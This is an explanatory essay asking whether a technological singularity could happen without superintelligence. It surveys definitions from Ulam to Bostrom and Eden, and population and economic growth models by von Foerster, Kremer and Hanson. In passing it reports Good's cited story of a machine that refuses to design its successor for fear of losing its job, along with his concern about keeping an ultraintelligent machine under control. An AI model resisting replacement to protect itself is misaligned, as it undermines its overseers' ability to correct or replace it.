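# Can a technological singularity happen without superintelligence?

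## Where does the idea of a technological singularity come from?

A technological singularity is a supposed turning point at which technology changes human life so fast, or so deeply, that human affairs as we know them cannot continue. In the best-known version, the cause is a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in virtually all domains, and some writers make that intellect part of the definition. Others use the word for any large enough technological upheaval, whatever its cause, which might be runaway economic growth or self-replicating machines. Under this broader definition, a singularity could happen without anything much more intelligent than a person. The idea did not originally involve a superior intellect, but it came to include one within a decade.

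### From accelerating progress to an intelligence explosion

The word "singularity" entered the discussion of technology in an obituary of John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician who helped to found game theory and the theory of computing and who died in February 1957. In the obituary, *John von Neumann*, his friend and fellow mathematician Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever-accelerating progress of technology and the changes in how people live. Ulam wrote that these seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

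Ulam did not elaborate. The sentence follows a remark of von Neumann's that humanity might one day lose interest in science, and the next paragraph turns to von Neumann's sense of humour. The sentence is a paraphrase, and Ulam does not record who in the conversation first used the word "singularity", though later writers credit von Neumann. He does make clear that the supposed cause is the accelerating progress of technology in general, and he mentions no thinking machine or improved human being.

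In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity is no longer well-behaved. For example, one divided by a positive number grows without limit as that number shrinks towards zero, and is undefined at zero. By analogy, a singularity in history would be a date beyond which the usual ways of projecting the present forward no longer work.

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had served as a statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, proposed a different cause. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Designing machines is intellectual work, so this machine would be better at it than any human. Since human designers managed to build it, it ought to be able to design a machine better than itself, and that machine could do the same. Good called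 the result an "intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which smarter systems design still smarter ones and human intelligence falls far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The loop can't start without a first ultraintelligent machine, so Good had to explain why anybody would build one. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine with a man's intelligence was pointless, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of average intelligence would not be worth the cost, but thought it fairly probable that whoever could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice as much. This was a guess, and he offered no calculation for it. He also considered a science-fiction story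 in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job. He answered that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his argument only gives a reason to expect the first improvement. An explosion also requires each new generation to be able to make the next improvement, and the problems might get harder faster than the designers get better. Much of the later dispute about intelligence explosions is about whether the problems would outpace the designers in this way.

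Good's argument also reversed the order of events. Ulam described a general acceleration leading up to the singularity, whereas Good's argument required one particular invention before the great acceleration.

### Vinge and Kurzweil

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, combined von Neumann's term with the cause Good had proposed. He touched on the subject in *Omni* magazine in 1983 and gave his fullest early account in a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium ten years later. In that paper, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that the world was on the edge of a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth, and that the change would come from using technology to create entities with greater-than-human intelligence.

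Vinge saw four ways in which this could happen:

- Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
- The link between a person and a computer might become so close that the user reasonably counts as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

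Only the first of these is artificial intelligence in the ordinary sense. Vinge contrasted it with intelligence amplification, which means raising human ability through tools, networks, interfaces or biology instead of building a separate machine mind. He thought amplification was very likely easier, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans. He believed that even in 1993, a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test in existence. Good had similarly expected that in the years before the first ultraintelligent machine, the best intellectual work would perhaps come from people and machines in very close partnership.

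Vinge used an analogy with evolution to explain why greater intelligence would make such a difference. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, because they can test something only by living or dying by it. Humans can test ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such tests much faster would outpace humans in the same way, and would then create even more intelligent minds in even less time. Vinge expected the old rules to stop applying, "perhaps in the blink of an eye", and forecasting to become impossible. He reported that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future" because their most careful extrapolations ended in something unknowable, and soon. The analogy makes the claim understandable but does little to establish it, because the step from animal to human happened once and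 nobody knows whether another like it is possible.

Good had thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. Vinge noted a friend's complaint that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within the next thirty, and wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, on which the first three routes depend. Nobody knew how much hardware a mind requires. At a workshop in 1992, a minority of the participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's computing power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, in which case the computers could fall short by a factor of as much as ten billion.

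Vinge considered superhuman minds the essence of the singularity, and he read von Neumann as having had only "normal progress" in mind. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did more than anyone to popularise the idea after Vinge, returned to wording closer to Ulam's. *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), defines the Singularity solely by the pace and depth of change, as a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that it transforms human life irreversibly.

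Kurzweil's definition of the singularity doesn't mention superintelligence, but his forecast of how it will arrive includes a great deal of it. He expects human thinking to merge with its technology, until by the end of this century the nonbiological part of our intelligence is trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence. A set of questions and answers about *The Singularity Is Near* describes even this merger as "just the precursor" to a stage in which nonbiological intelligence redesigns itself in ever quicker cycles. Kurzweil also asks whether progress can keep speeding up once people can't think fast enough to keep up, and concedes that for unenhanced humans it cannot. A reader can still accept his definition without accepting this forecast.

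### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Talk of acceleration usually refers to one of two patterns of growth. In exponential growth, the doubling time stays constant. Kurzweil illustrates this with a lake where the lily pads double in number every few days. For months they cover less than one per cent of the water, and the owner goes on holiday. Seven doublings later, there are 128 times as many pads and they cover the whole lake. The pads doubled at the same rate throughout, but each doubling added more pads than the last. An exponential curve has no special date at which growth turns explosive. Kurzweil calls such a point the "knee of the curve", but its position depends on the scale of the graph.

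In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit before a fixed date. In the table, both quantities start at 1 and take ten years to double for the first time. The exponential quantity keeps doubling every ten years, while each doubling of the hyperbolic quantity takes half as long as the one before.

| Size reached | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth |
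|---|---|---|
| 1 | year 0 | year 0 |
| 2 | year 10 | year 10 |
| 4 | year 20 | year 15 |
| 8 | year 30 | year 17.5 |
| 16 | year 40 | year 18.75 |
| 32 | year 50 | year 19.4 |
| 1,024 | year 100 | year 19.98 |

However many more doublings occur, the last column never passes year 20. On that date the formula gives an infinite value, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. No population or economy can be infinite, so growth that follows such a curve must depart from it by then, however well the curve fits the past. The cause could be a shortage, a slowdown or a change in how growth works.

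Kurzweil, by contrast, states that all growth rates remain finite in his Singularity, and that the curve will merely look vertical to people who have not enhanced themselves. He holds that the pace of technical innovation doubles every decade, and that some technologies grow faster than exponentially because the growth rate itself rises. His evidence for acceleration includes fifteen lists of milestones in the history of life and technology, in which the gaps shorten towards the present. The agreement between the lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because compilers who all found recent events more noteworthy than remote ones would produce the same pattern.

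The evidence from economic history is mixed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reports estimates by the economist Robin Hanson that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years in industrial ones. Growth was exponential within each era, but the doubling time fell sharply from one era to the next, and another drop of similar size would bring it to about two weeks. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) places little weight on this pattern and avoids the word "singularity" because writers have used it in so many senses.

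### What counts as a superintelligence

Most writers now use Bostrom's definitions of superintelligence. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at almost everything, from science to dealing with other people. His 2014 book, quoted in AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?*, defines it as "any intellect that greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" and does so "in virtually all domains of interest". This excludes a chess program, however strong, because it is superhuman at only one thing.

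*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises the book's three forms of superintelligence, which include speed and quality. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but so much faster that the outside world seems very slow to it. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, just as humans can do work that other animals cannot. Vinge had drawn a similar distinction in 1993 between "weak" and "strong" superhumanity. He doubted that speed alone would achieve much, because a dog's mind running very fast might never arrive at a human insight, even after a thousand years of a dog's experience. Bostrom is less dismissive of speed because he thinks each form could eventually bring about the others.

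The remaining form, collective superintelligence, makes it less clear what counts as superintelligence. It consists of many lesser minds, and its makers can improve it by adding members or organising them better. That description alone would seem to include large companies and the whole of science, both of which Bostrom ruled out in 1998 because they are not intellects and do much worse than a single brain at many things, such as holding a real-time conversation. The later definition excludes them by setting a threshold. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site, the group's overall performance must vastly outstrip that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Today's institutions are current systems, so they cannot meet it. A future organisation of ordinary people might, if it performed well enough, but no one has said exactly how well it would have to perform.

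None of these definitions requires a computer. Bostrom's earlier one allows for cultured brain tissue, and AISafety.info notes that a human with enough technological augmentation could qualify. "Without AI" and "without superintelligence" are therefore separate conditions. If biologists raised a generation of people far cleverer than anyone now alive, and those people remade the world, superintelligence would have caused the change without AI. A world where machines did most of the work, but none was cleverer than a capable person, would have AI without superintelligence, unless the machines worked together so well that they amounted to a collective superintelligence.

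## Does the definition of a singularity require superintelligence?

Writers disagree about what "technological singularity" means, and some define it in a way that settles whether it requires superintelligence. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* identifies nine meanings in the literature and names proponents for most of them. The table lists the meanings in Sandberg's order. The last column, added here, shows whether superintelligence is part of the definition, one possible cause of the event, or absent.

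| Meaning | What happens | Proponents | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Kurzweil; the futurist John Smart | Absent |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology | The computer scientist Gary Flake | Absent |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Good; the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky | Part of the definition |
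| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology creates minds smarter than human ones | The Singularity Institute, a research group | Part of the definition |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict | Vinge | One possible cause |
| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation | The Jesuit thinker Teilhard de Chardin; the cyberneticists Turchin and Heylighen | One possible cause |
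| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings rising rewards and rising instability, until a crisis | The physicists Sornette and West | Absent |
| Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down | The forecaster Theodore Modis | Absent |
| Infinite progress | Progress in some field becomes infinitely fast at a finite date | Few, if any | Absent |

Only two of the nine definitions require superintelligence, and one of them, the intelligence explosion, requires it only on a natural reading. A feedback loop could start and then stall before any mind greatly exceeded the best human ones. Most people would hesitate to call that an explosion, so the table lists this definition as requiring superintelligence.

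However, counting meanings doesn't show which ones people use most. Sandberg's three major groupings are accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. He also warns that many writers, including Vinge in 1993, mix several meanings.

### Yudkowsky's three schools

Yudkowsky had described almost the same three groups in a 2007 essay for the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He gave each group a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

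| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past | Nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do without being as smart, so that future is absolutely unpredictable |
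| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement on average, and the process races up to superintelligence |

The threshold of one in the last strong claim works like the threshold in a nuclear chain reaction. If ten improvements lead to nine more of similar size, those nine lead to about eight, and the process dies out. If ten lead to eleven, the process keeps growing until it reaches a physical limit.

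Yudkowsky points out that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends the present trend in computer hardware to 2099, past the arrival of machines smarter than people. The forecaster assumes that those machines will not change the rate of progress, which contradicts the strong claim about an explosion. The forecaster also assumes that the world they create is predictable, which contradicts the strong claim about an event horizon.

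The accelerating-change school, which combines Sandberg's meanings of accelerating change and self-improving technology, does not require superintelligence, but the intelligence-explosion school does. Sandberg and Yudkowsky differ over the event-horizon school. Sandberg allows rapid change alone to create a prediction horizon, whereas Yudkowsky's event horizon arises only from minds that surpass ours. Ulam used "singularity" in this context twenty-five years before Vinge first wrote about it, although Yudkowsky credits Vinge with coining the word and therefore calls the event horizon its original meaning.

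Yudkowsky also holds that a school of thought needs an argument from premises to a conclusion, and he dismisses the inflexion point as only a definition. By the same standard, anyone who includes superintelligence in the definition of a singularity needs to explain why nothing else would qualify.

### The case for requiring it

Vinge considered superhuman minds the essence of the singularity because, without them, he expected "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". In the future he described without such minds, computer hardware stops improving in the early 2000s because nobody can automate the design work needed for further improvement. People have very powerful machines, but none ever "wakes up". He wrote that this period would probably look like a golden age and would also be the end of progress.

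Vinge took this picture from Gunther Stent, a molecular biologist at Berkeley who published *The Coming of the Golden Age* in 1969. Two Caltech scientists, Dickerson and Delbrück, each reviewed the book for the institute's magazine. They say Stent thought progress limits itself. People who grow up in insecurity develop a strong drive to master the world, because their survival may depend on it. When they succeed, their children grow up in safety and lack the same drive. Stent believed this decline had begun in the West in the nineteenth century, with industrial wealth and liberal democracy.

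Stent expected the arts and sciences to end as well. He thought artists had loosened the rules of style so far that no further change was possible. Chemistry and biology would run out of deep problems. Physics would not, but its research would become too expensive and its purpose unclear, and the human brain might not be capable of the mathematics of the future. A few driven people would keep the economy running while everyone else lived at leisure, in a society he compared to Polynesia.

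Delbrück called the book bold and important. Dickerson was much less convinced, and complained that Stent argued chemistry would end because its subject is finite and physics would end because its subject is infinite. He based his main objection on the Neolithic Revolution, when people in the Middle East began to change from hunting and gathering to farming around 9000 BC. Farming also freed people from a constant struggle to survive, but most of them did not become idle, and the surplus supported artisans, cities and eventually writing.

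Stent supports Vinge less than the citation suggests. Stent expected people to lose the will to go on, or to run out of things to discover, whereas Vinge expected willing engineers to face designs too complicated for them. Vinge also noted that Stent himself had said transhuman intelligence would be sufficient to break his forecast. That does not make it necessary, because something else might break the forecast too.

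In 1998, Hanson collected comments from 13 people on Vinge's idea of the singularity in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and Vinge replied to them. He agreed with Bostrom that nanotechnology, which builds products molecule by molecule, would not lead to a singularity without superintelligence. Tools and design problems would become so complex that overall progress would level off. Vinge also agreed with Sandberg that people could reasonably use the word "singularity" in several ways, but said he used it only for one particular form of progress.

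That concession means Vinge's case for superintelligence is a prediction about what happens to progress without it, not a rule for how other people should use the word "singularity." If the prediction is wrong, a singularity in von Neumann's broader sense could happen without superintelligence.

Finney (1998) and other members of an email list then discussed the idea with Vinge for two weeks. Hanson had hoped to examine a specific theory, but he gave up during the discussion and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come when superhumans did.

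A broader argument comes from the computer scientist Amnon Eden, who organised conference sessions on the subject in 2009 and 2010 and co-edited a volume of essays in which critics answered each contributor. After this work, Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, concluded that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share three features:

- Acceleration is faster and faster growth in some quantity, which might be intelligence, economic output or the computing power that a dollar buys.
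- Discontinuity is a turning point in human history, beyond which we cannot foresee events, just as we cannot see into a black hole.
- Superintelligence is the appearance of minds so capable that an IQ score no longer tells us anything useful about them.

Eden counts both machines and enhanced humans as possible superintelligences. He thinks much of the public confusion comes from mixing up the two, since writers usually present superintelligent machines as a danger and human enhancement as a triumph.

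### The case against requiring it

Eden's conclusion depends on which accounts are considered careful, and he gives no test of carefulness independent of the three features. He quotes the sentence from Ulam's obituary for the feature of discontinuity and calls it von Neumann's "canonical definition", but neither that sentence nor Kurzweil's definition mentions superintelligence. Eden acknowledges in a footnote that the definition he and his colleagues published in 2013 also left out superintelligence, because they thought the rest of their account implied it.

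Even if every careful forecaster predicted superintelligence, that would not make it part of the meaning of "singularity". Every serious plan for landing people on the Moon has involved a rocket, but arriving by another method would still be a Moon landing. Eden's survey is good evidence that people who expect a singularity soon also expect superintelligence, but much weaker evidence about whether a singularity could happen without it.

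Two of Sandberg's meanings show how a singularity might happen without superintelligence. In self-improving technology, better instruments and materials help people of ordinary ability to make still better ones. In a phase transition, the way the parts of a system fit together changes. Sandberg describes one version, the metasystem transition, in which separate systems join into a larger one with a new level of control above them, as when single cells became parts of animals. The control is crude at first and mainly coordinates the parts, which later specialise and often come to depend on the whole. Some theorists expect all or part of humanity to become a "super-organism" by a similar process.

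A human super-organism might be a collective superintelligence, but a metasystem transition need not produce one. Plants, for example, are made of many cells but are not clever. Sandberg adds that this kind of model is largely qualitative. Without a detailed account of how the parts behave, it cannot predict when a transition will occur or what it will produce.

Superintelligence can also arrive without acceleration. In a model that Sandberg calls "linear takeover", human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same amount each year and eventually overtakes it. The change would feel sudden, because people notice small differences between minds near their own level but hardly notice differences between minds far below it. Eden's definition would not count this as a singularity unless something else accelerated, whereas the Singularity Institute's would. Writers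 who agree that superintelligence is essential can therefore still disagree about whether a singularity has happened.

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson objects to a different part of Eden's definition. Eden reads him as accepting acceleration and superintelligence but playing down discontinuity. Chaisson (2014), in *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*, measures the complexity of a system by how much energy flows through each gram of it per second. By his estimates, the figure for human societies has risen from about 40,000 ergs (an erg is a ten-millionth of a joule) among hunter-gatherers to 100,000 among early farmers and 500,000 for the average person today. The figure for machines has risen much faster, reaching about 100 million for modern military jets.

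Chaisson concludes that change is accelerating and that smart machines will challenge human dominance, but he finds no evidence of "an event of singular import or uniqueness". He compares the coming change with the beginning of language, the first many-celled organisms and the origin of life. He is willing to call these earlier events singularities, so his use of the word includes events that involved no superintelligence.

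Chaisson's energy figures give this argument little support. He says himself that they measure complexity, not intelligence, and they rank a fighter jet far above a human brain, so they are weak evidence about whether machines will out-think people. His historical comparison is more useful, but it is better evidence that a singularity would not be unique than that it would not be a drastic break with the past. The appearance of many-celled life may have been one of a long series of transitions, but it was still a drastic break with what came before. A technological change could likewise be ordinary on the scale of the universe and still end human affairs as we know them.

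### How much of this is a quarrel about a word?

In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because people disagree about what a word means. One way to find out whether a dispute is verbal is to separate the word's meanings and see whether any disagreement remains. Chalmers borrows an example from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves so that the trunk is always between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. People arguing about this agree on how the man and the squirrel moved, so they have nothing left to argue about once they separate the two meanings.

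Chalmers tests whether a dispute is verbal by banning the disputed word. The parties then look for a remaining disagreement that they can state without the word and that was part of the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute was about more than language; if not, it was probably verbal. The exception is a dispute about a concept so basic that no other words can express it, and "singularity" is hardly that basic. For questions of the form "What is X?", Chalmers suggests replacing the word with a separate numbered term for each proposed definition.

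"Singularity-1" can mean a technological change that ends human affairs as we know them, whatever its cause, and "singularity-2" can mean an intelligence explosion that leads rapidly to superintelligence. Chalmers uses the second definition in *The Singularity*. Singularity-2 requires superintelligence by definition, but this doesn't show whether singularity-1 does.

Chalmers stresses that a dispute over the same sentence can be verbal between one pair of people and real between another. Vinge and Sandberg had little left to argue about once Vinge accepted that "singularity" had other reasonable uses. But suppose Vinge were arguing with someone who thought ordinary engineers could transform the world with nanotechnology. Even if they stopped using the word, they would still disagree about whether progress levels off when no mind is much better than a human one, so their dispute would be only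 partly verbal.

The answer also depends on how "superintelligence" is defined. In the 1998 email discussion, Damien Sullivan argued that much of what people expected from the singularity had already happened. He had heard that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, and concluded that companies and markets already act as superintelligences that make things too complicated for any one person to understand. If he is right, no modern upheaval could happen without superintelligence, because every modern economy contains it. Bostrom's later definition avoids this result because its threshold excludes today's organisations.

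Definitions can still matter in practice. Chalmers points out that what counts as "marriage" or "torture" has serious consequences, even when the facts are not in doubt. Eden wrote his report to inform policy makers. Officials who adopted his definition might watch for superintelligent minds and neglect other technologies that could transform society just as deeply.

Once the word is out of the way, there is a conceptual question, a causal question and a historical question to answer.

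Technology could end human affairs as we know them without superintelligence, and calling this a singularity would be contradictory only if someone defined the term to require superintelligence. Dickerson's example of the Neolithic Revolution comes close to an actual case. It changed how almost everyone lived, and the people who brought it about were no cleverer than the hunters before them. But it spread slowly, so it does not show that such a change could also be rapid.

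The causal question is whether anything other than superintelligence could produce a change on this scale. Vinge thought nothing else could, because human designers would become the bottleneck. A definition can't settle this question, which depends on evidence about economic growth, reproduction, tools and machines.

A singularity without superintelligence could be possible but never happen. For example, ordinary people might be able to bring one about in two centuries, but superintelligence might arrive long before then. An upheaval could also begin without superintelligence and later produce it.

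### Four tests

Four tests make it possible to compare different scenarios without first agreeing on a definition.

**Does change speed up beyond earlier rates?** Hanson argued in 1998 that Vinge's claim was radical because of its timing. Most thoughtful people accept that our descendants could transform the world beyond recognition in a billion years, but Vinge expected this to take a few years once superhuman machines arrived. There is no agreed minimum speed, and Sandberg notes that writers have imagined singularities on every timescale from the computational to the historical. The fairest comparison is with the fastest sustained change of the same kind so far.

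**Does it break irreversibly with human affairs as known?** The break has to affect something basic to human life, such as how people are born, how they support themselves or who makes decisions. It also has to be something a later generation couldn't easily abandon, as it could a fashion or a policy. It doesn't have to be unique in history, as Chaisson's examples show.

**Does prediction fail?** A scenario passes this test if the methods that used to forecast the main features of society no longer work, even if some simple predictions still do. Requiring all prediction to fail would be too strict. Finney pointed out that even insects have a crude working model of humans, since butterflies avoid us as they avoid other large animals, and this often serves them well. By 1998 Vinge was describing progress after the singularity as "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress, a description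 Hanson found hard to object to.

For a singularity to count as happening without superintelligence, superintelligence must not cause the change, take part in it or appear before the break is complete. This applies to enhanced humans and organised groups as well as to machines. A scenario in which ordinary people start the change and a superintelligence finishes it would not count.

Stent's golden age shows why a scenario needs to be checked against all four. It involves no superintelligence, and a world without ambition, art or science would arguably be a break with human affairs as we know them. But change slows down instead of speeding up, and a society where little new happens should be easier to predict than ours. The Neolithic Revolution meets more of the four. It broke with the hunter-gatherer way of life without superintelligence, and by Hanson's estimates economic growth became much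 faster. No hunter could have foreseen cities and writing. Yet the economy took centuries to double, so a person living through the change might hardly have noticed it.

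## Can growth run away with nothing smarter than people?

In several models, long-run growth keeps speeding up although nobody becomes cleverer. A larger population cooperates better or invents more, and its inventions support a still larger population. These models give a reason to doubt Vinge's expectation that progress would level off without superhuman minds because human designers would face problems too complicated for them. The models match estimates of world population surprisingly well until the late twentieth century, when births fell too far for the pattern to continue.

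### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated in *Doomsday* (1960) that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years.

They started from the usual equation for a population with unlimited food and no enemies. If N is the number of individuals, and a is the number of births minus deaths per head each year, the population grows at the rate

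dN/dt = aN

If a is constant, growth is exponential. Biologists often assume instead that a falls as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food and make easier prey. The population then levels off at a ceiling, as a fruit fly population does in a milk bottle.

Von Foerster and colleagues thought humans might be an exception because they can communicate. Animals that communicate poorly mostly compete with one another, and one animal's gain is nearly always another's loss. People can form coalitions. If everyone belonged to one coalition, the whole population would be like a single player in a game against nature, and a bigger coalition might play better. So they assumed that a rises with N:

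a = a₀N^(1/k)

Here a₀ and k are constants to estimate from the data. The case k = 1 shows most simply what follows. The number of people added each year is then proportional to N², so a population twice as large adds four times as many. This also means that 1/N falls by the same amount every year. A quantity that falls by a fixed amount each year reaches zero on a definite date, and when 1/N is zero, N is infinite. For any positive k, the solution is

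N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

where t₀ is the date of infinity, which they called doomsday, and K is another constant.

To test the formula, they collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, leaving out any that seemed to be copied from another. The best fit had t₀ = 2026.87, give or take 5.50 years, with K = 1.79 × 10¹¹ and k = 0.990. The typical error was about 7 per cent. The formula gives 2.8 billion people for 1960, when the real population was about 3 billion.

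The 0.87 does correspond to mid-November, but an uncertainty of five and a half years makes the day meaningless. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the population biologist Joel Cohen says the date was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

The formula also gives the doubling time as (1 − 2^(−1/k)) times the time left until doomsday. With k = 0.990, the doubling time is 0.503 of the time left. (A scanned copy of the paper has 0.445, which doesn't follow from the formula.) In 1960, with 67 years left, the next doubling was due to take about 34 years and the one after that about 17.

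Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This makes the date sound more stable than it was, because Charlemagne's and Elizabeth's errors would each have been about a quarter of the time then remaining. The formula also works badly in the distant past, placing the first human 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

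### More people, more ideas

The 1960 paper does not explain in detail how a larger population raises its own growth rate. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) explains this by combining two assumptions from economics.

One assumption comes from Thomas Malthus, who held that the available technology limits the population. When farming improves, people have more surviving children. Land is fixed, so each additional worker adds less output than the last, and income per head eventually falls back to its old level. Kremer writes total output as AN^α, where A is the level of technology, N is the population and α is less than one. Income per head stays the same when the population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. If α is two-thirds, a 1 per cent improvement in technology eventually supports 3 per cent more people.

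The other assumption is that more people produce more ideas. It costs the same to invent a plough whether a thousand people use it or a million, and one farmer's use of the idea doesn't stop another from using it. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something however large the population is. Technology therefore improves at the rate gN, where g is inventiveness per person. Together the two assumptions give

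dN/dt = [g/(1 − α)]N²

This is von Foerster's equation with k = 1. More people have more ideas, the ideas produce more food, and the food supports more people.

No mind in this model is better than ours, because inventiveness per person, g, stays constant. A large population contains more exceptionally clever people than a small one, but only because it contains more people of every kind. A population of hundreds of billions, close enough to doomsday, might achieve so much more than today's world that it would meet Bostrom's definition of a collective superintelligence, but growth accelerated up to the present without one.

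Kremer's population estimates go back a million years. They put annual population growth at less than 0.001 per cent between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC, 0.037 per cent from then until the time of Christ, and 0.073 per cent from then until 1600. In the 1960s the population grew by 2 per cent a year. In most of his statistical tests, each additional billion people was associated with annual growth about half a percentage point higher. Von Foerster's constants imply almost the same figure.

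Kremer also found a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the sea and cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island off from one another. If ideas come from people, the larger regions should have advanced faster, because they started with more people. By 1500, when contact resumed, the regions' technology ranked in order of their size. The Old World had the most advanced technology and about 4.9 people per square kilometre. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, with perhaps 0.4 people per square kilometre. Australia had hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians had lost the ability to make bone tools, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. The chance of five regions falling into this order at random is 1 in 120.

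Five regions is a small sample, and they differed in more than size. Some had better land, or more plants and animals suitable for farming. Kremer's model predicts a population density in the Americas of about 0.06, far below the estimate. Even so, the comparison between regions is some of his best evidence, because it doesn't depend on knowing how many people were alive in 5000 BC. It also counts against the idea that technology speeds up by itself regardless of how many people there are.

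Growth can run away even if it rises more slowly than N². If the percentage growth rate is proportional to N^B, each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before, so growth is hyperbolic whenever B is greater than zero. If the first doubling takes 20 years, the formula reaches infinity after 40 years when B is 1, and after about 63 years when B is 0.55.

The researcher David Roodman made this point in a debate about Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*. He estimates B at about 0.55 for world economic output since 10,000 BC. Kremer similarly found that if each invention improved technology by a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, B would fall only to about two-thirds. Ideas can therefore become somewhat harder to find without stopping runaway growth, as long as better technology keeps producing more people.

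### One curve or several steps?

Other researchers see the same history as a few long periods of steady growth with jumps between them. The doubling times that Bostrom reported for hunters, farmers and industry come from Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which calls each period a "growth mode". A faster mode begins as a small part of the old economy and grows at its own rate until it dominates.

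Hanson fitted two versions to estimates of world output. In the simple version, total output is the sum of several exponentials. The blended version also allows an old mode and a new one to help or replace each other, so the change between them can be gradual.

| Mode | Doubling time (simple) | Became dominant (simple) | Doubling time (blended) | Became dominant (blended) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
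| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Both of Hanson's versions had an average error of less than 2 per cent. The best-fitting hyperbola had an error of 10 per cent and reached infinity in 2004. Hanson's versions have an advantage in this comparison because each has eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola like von Foerster's has three. More adjustable numbers usually make a curve fit better, even if it describes the underlying process no better.

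Hanson prefers the blended version, but its industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is much shorter than any the world has seen. He explained the gap by saying the economy was still in a slow transition. The essay *Hyperbolic growth* lists successive doublings of world output. The fastest took 15 years and ended in 1975, the next took 20 years, and the one after that was taking longer still. So far, the simple version's 15 years looks more accurate.

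Hanson's growth modes, like Kremer's loop, don't require anything smarter than people. He suggests that a mode may become possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. For industry, he tentatively suggests that the important change may have been that specialists began to share knowledge through publications and societies, instead of techniques spreading slowly from place to place. One clue is that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy still took about a century to double.

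In a later article, quoted by Econlib (2008), Hanson describes two forces that act on growth in every era. Innovators use up the easy ideas, which slows growth, but a larger economy can explore more ideas at once, which speeds it up. His forecast of an economy that doubles every two weeks or so rests on three earlier jumps, but one of them compares two very different things, the growth of animal brains and the growth of the human population. Hanson also doesn't expect people to manage the next jump alone. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he names machine intelligence "on a human level, if not higher" as a tool that could cause it.

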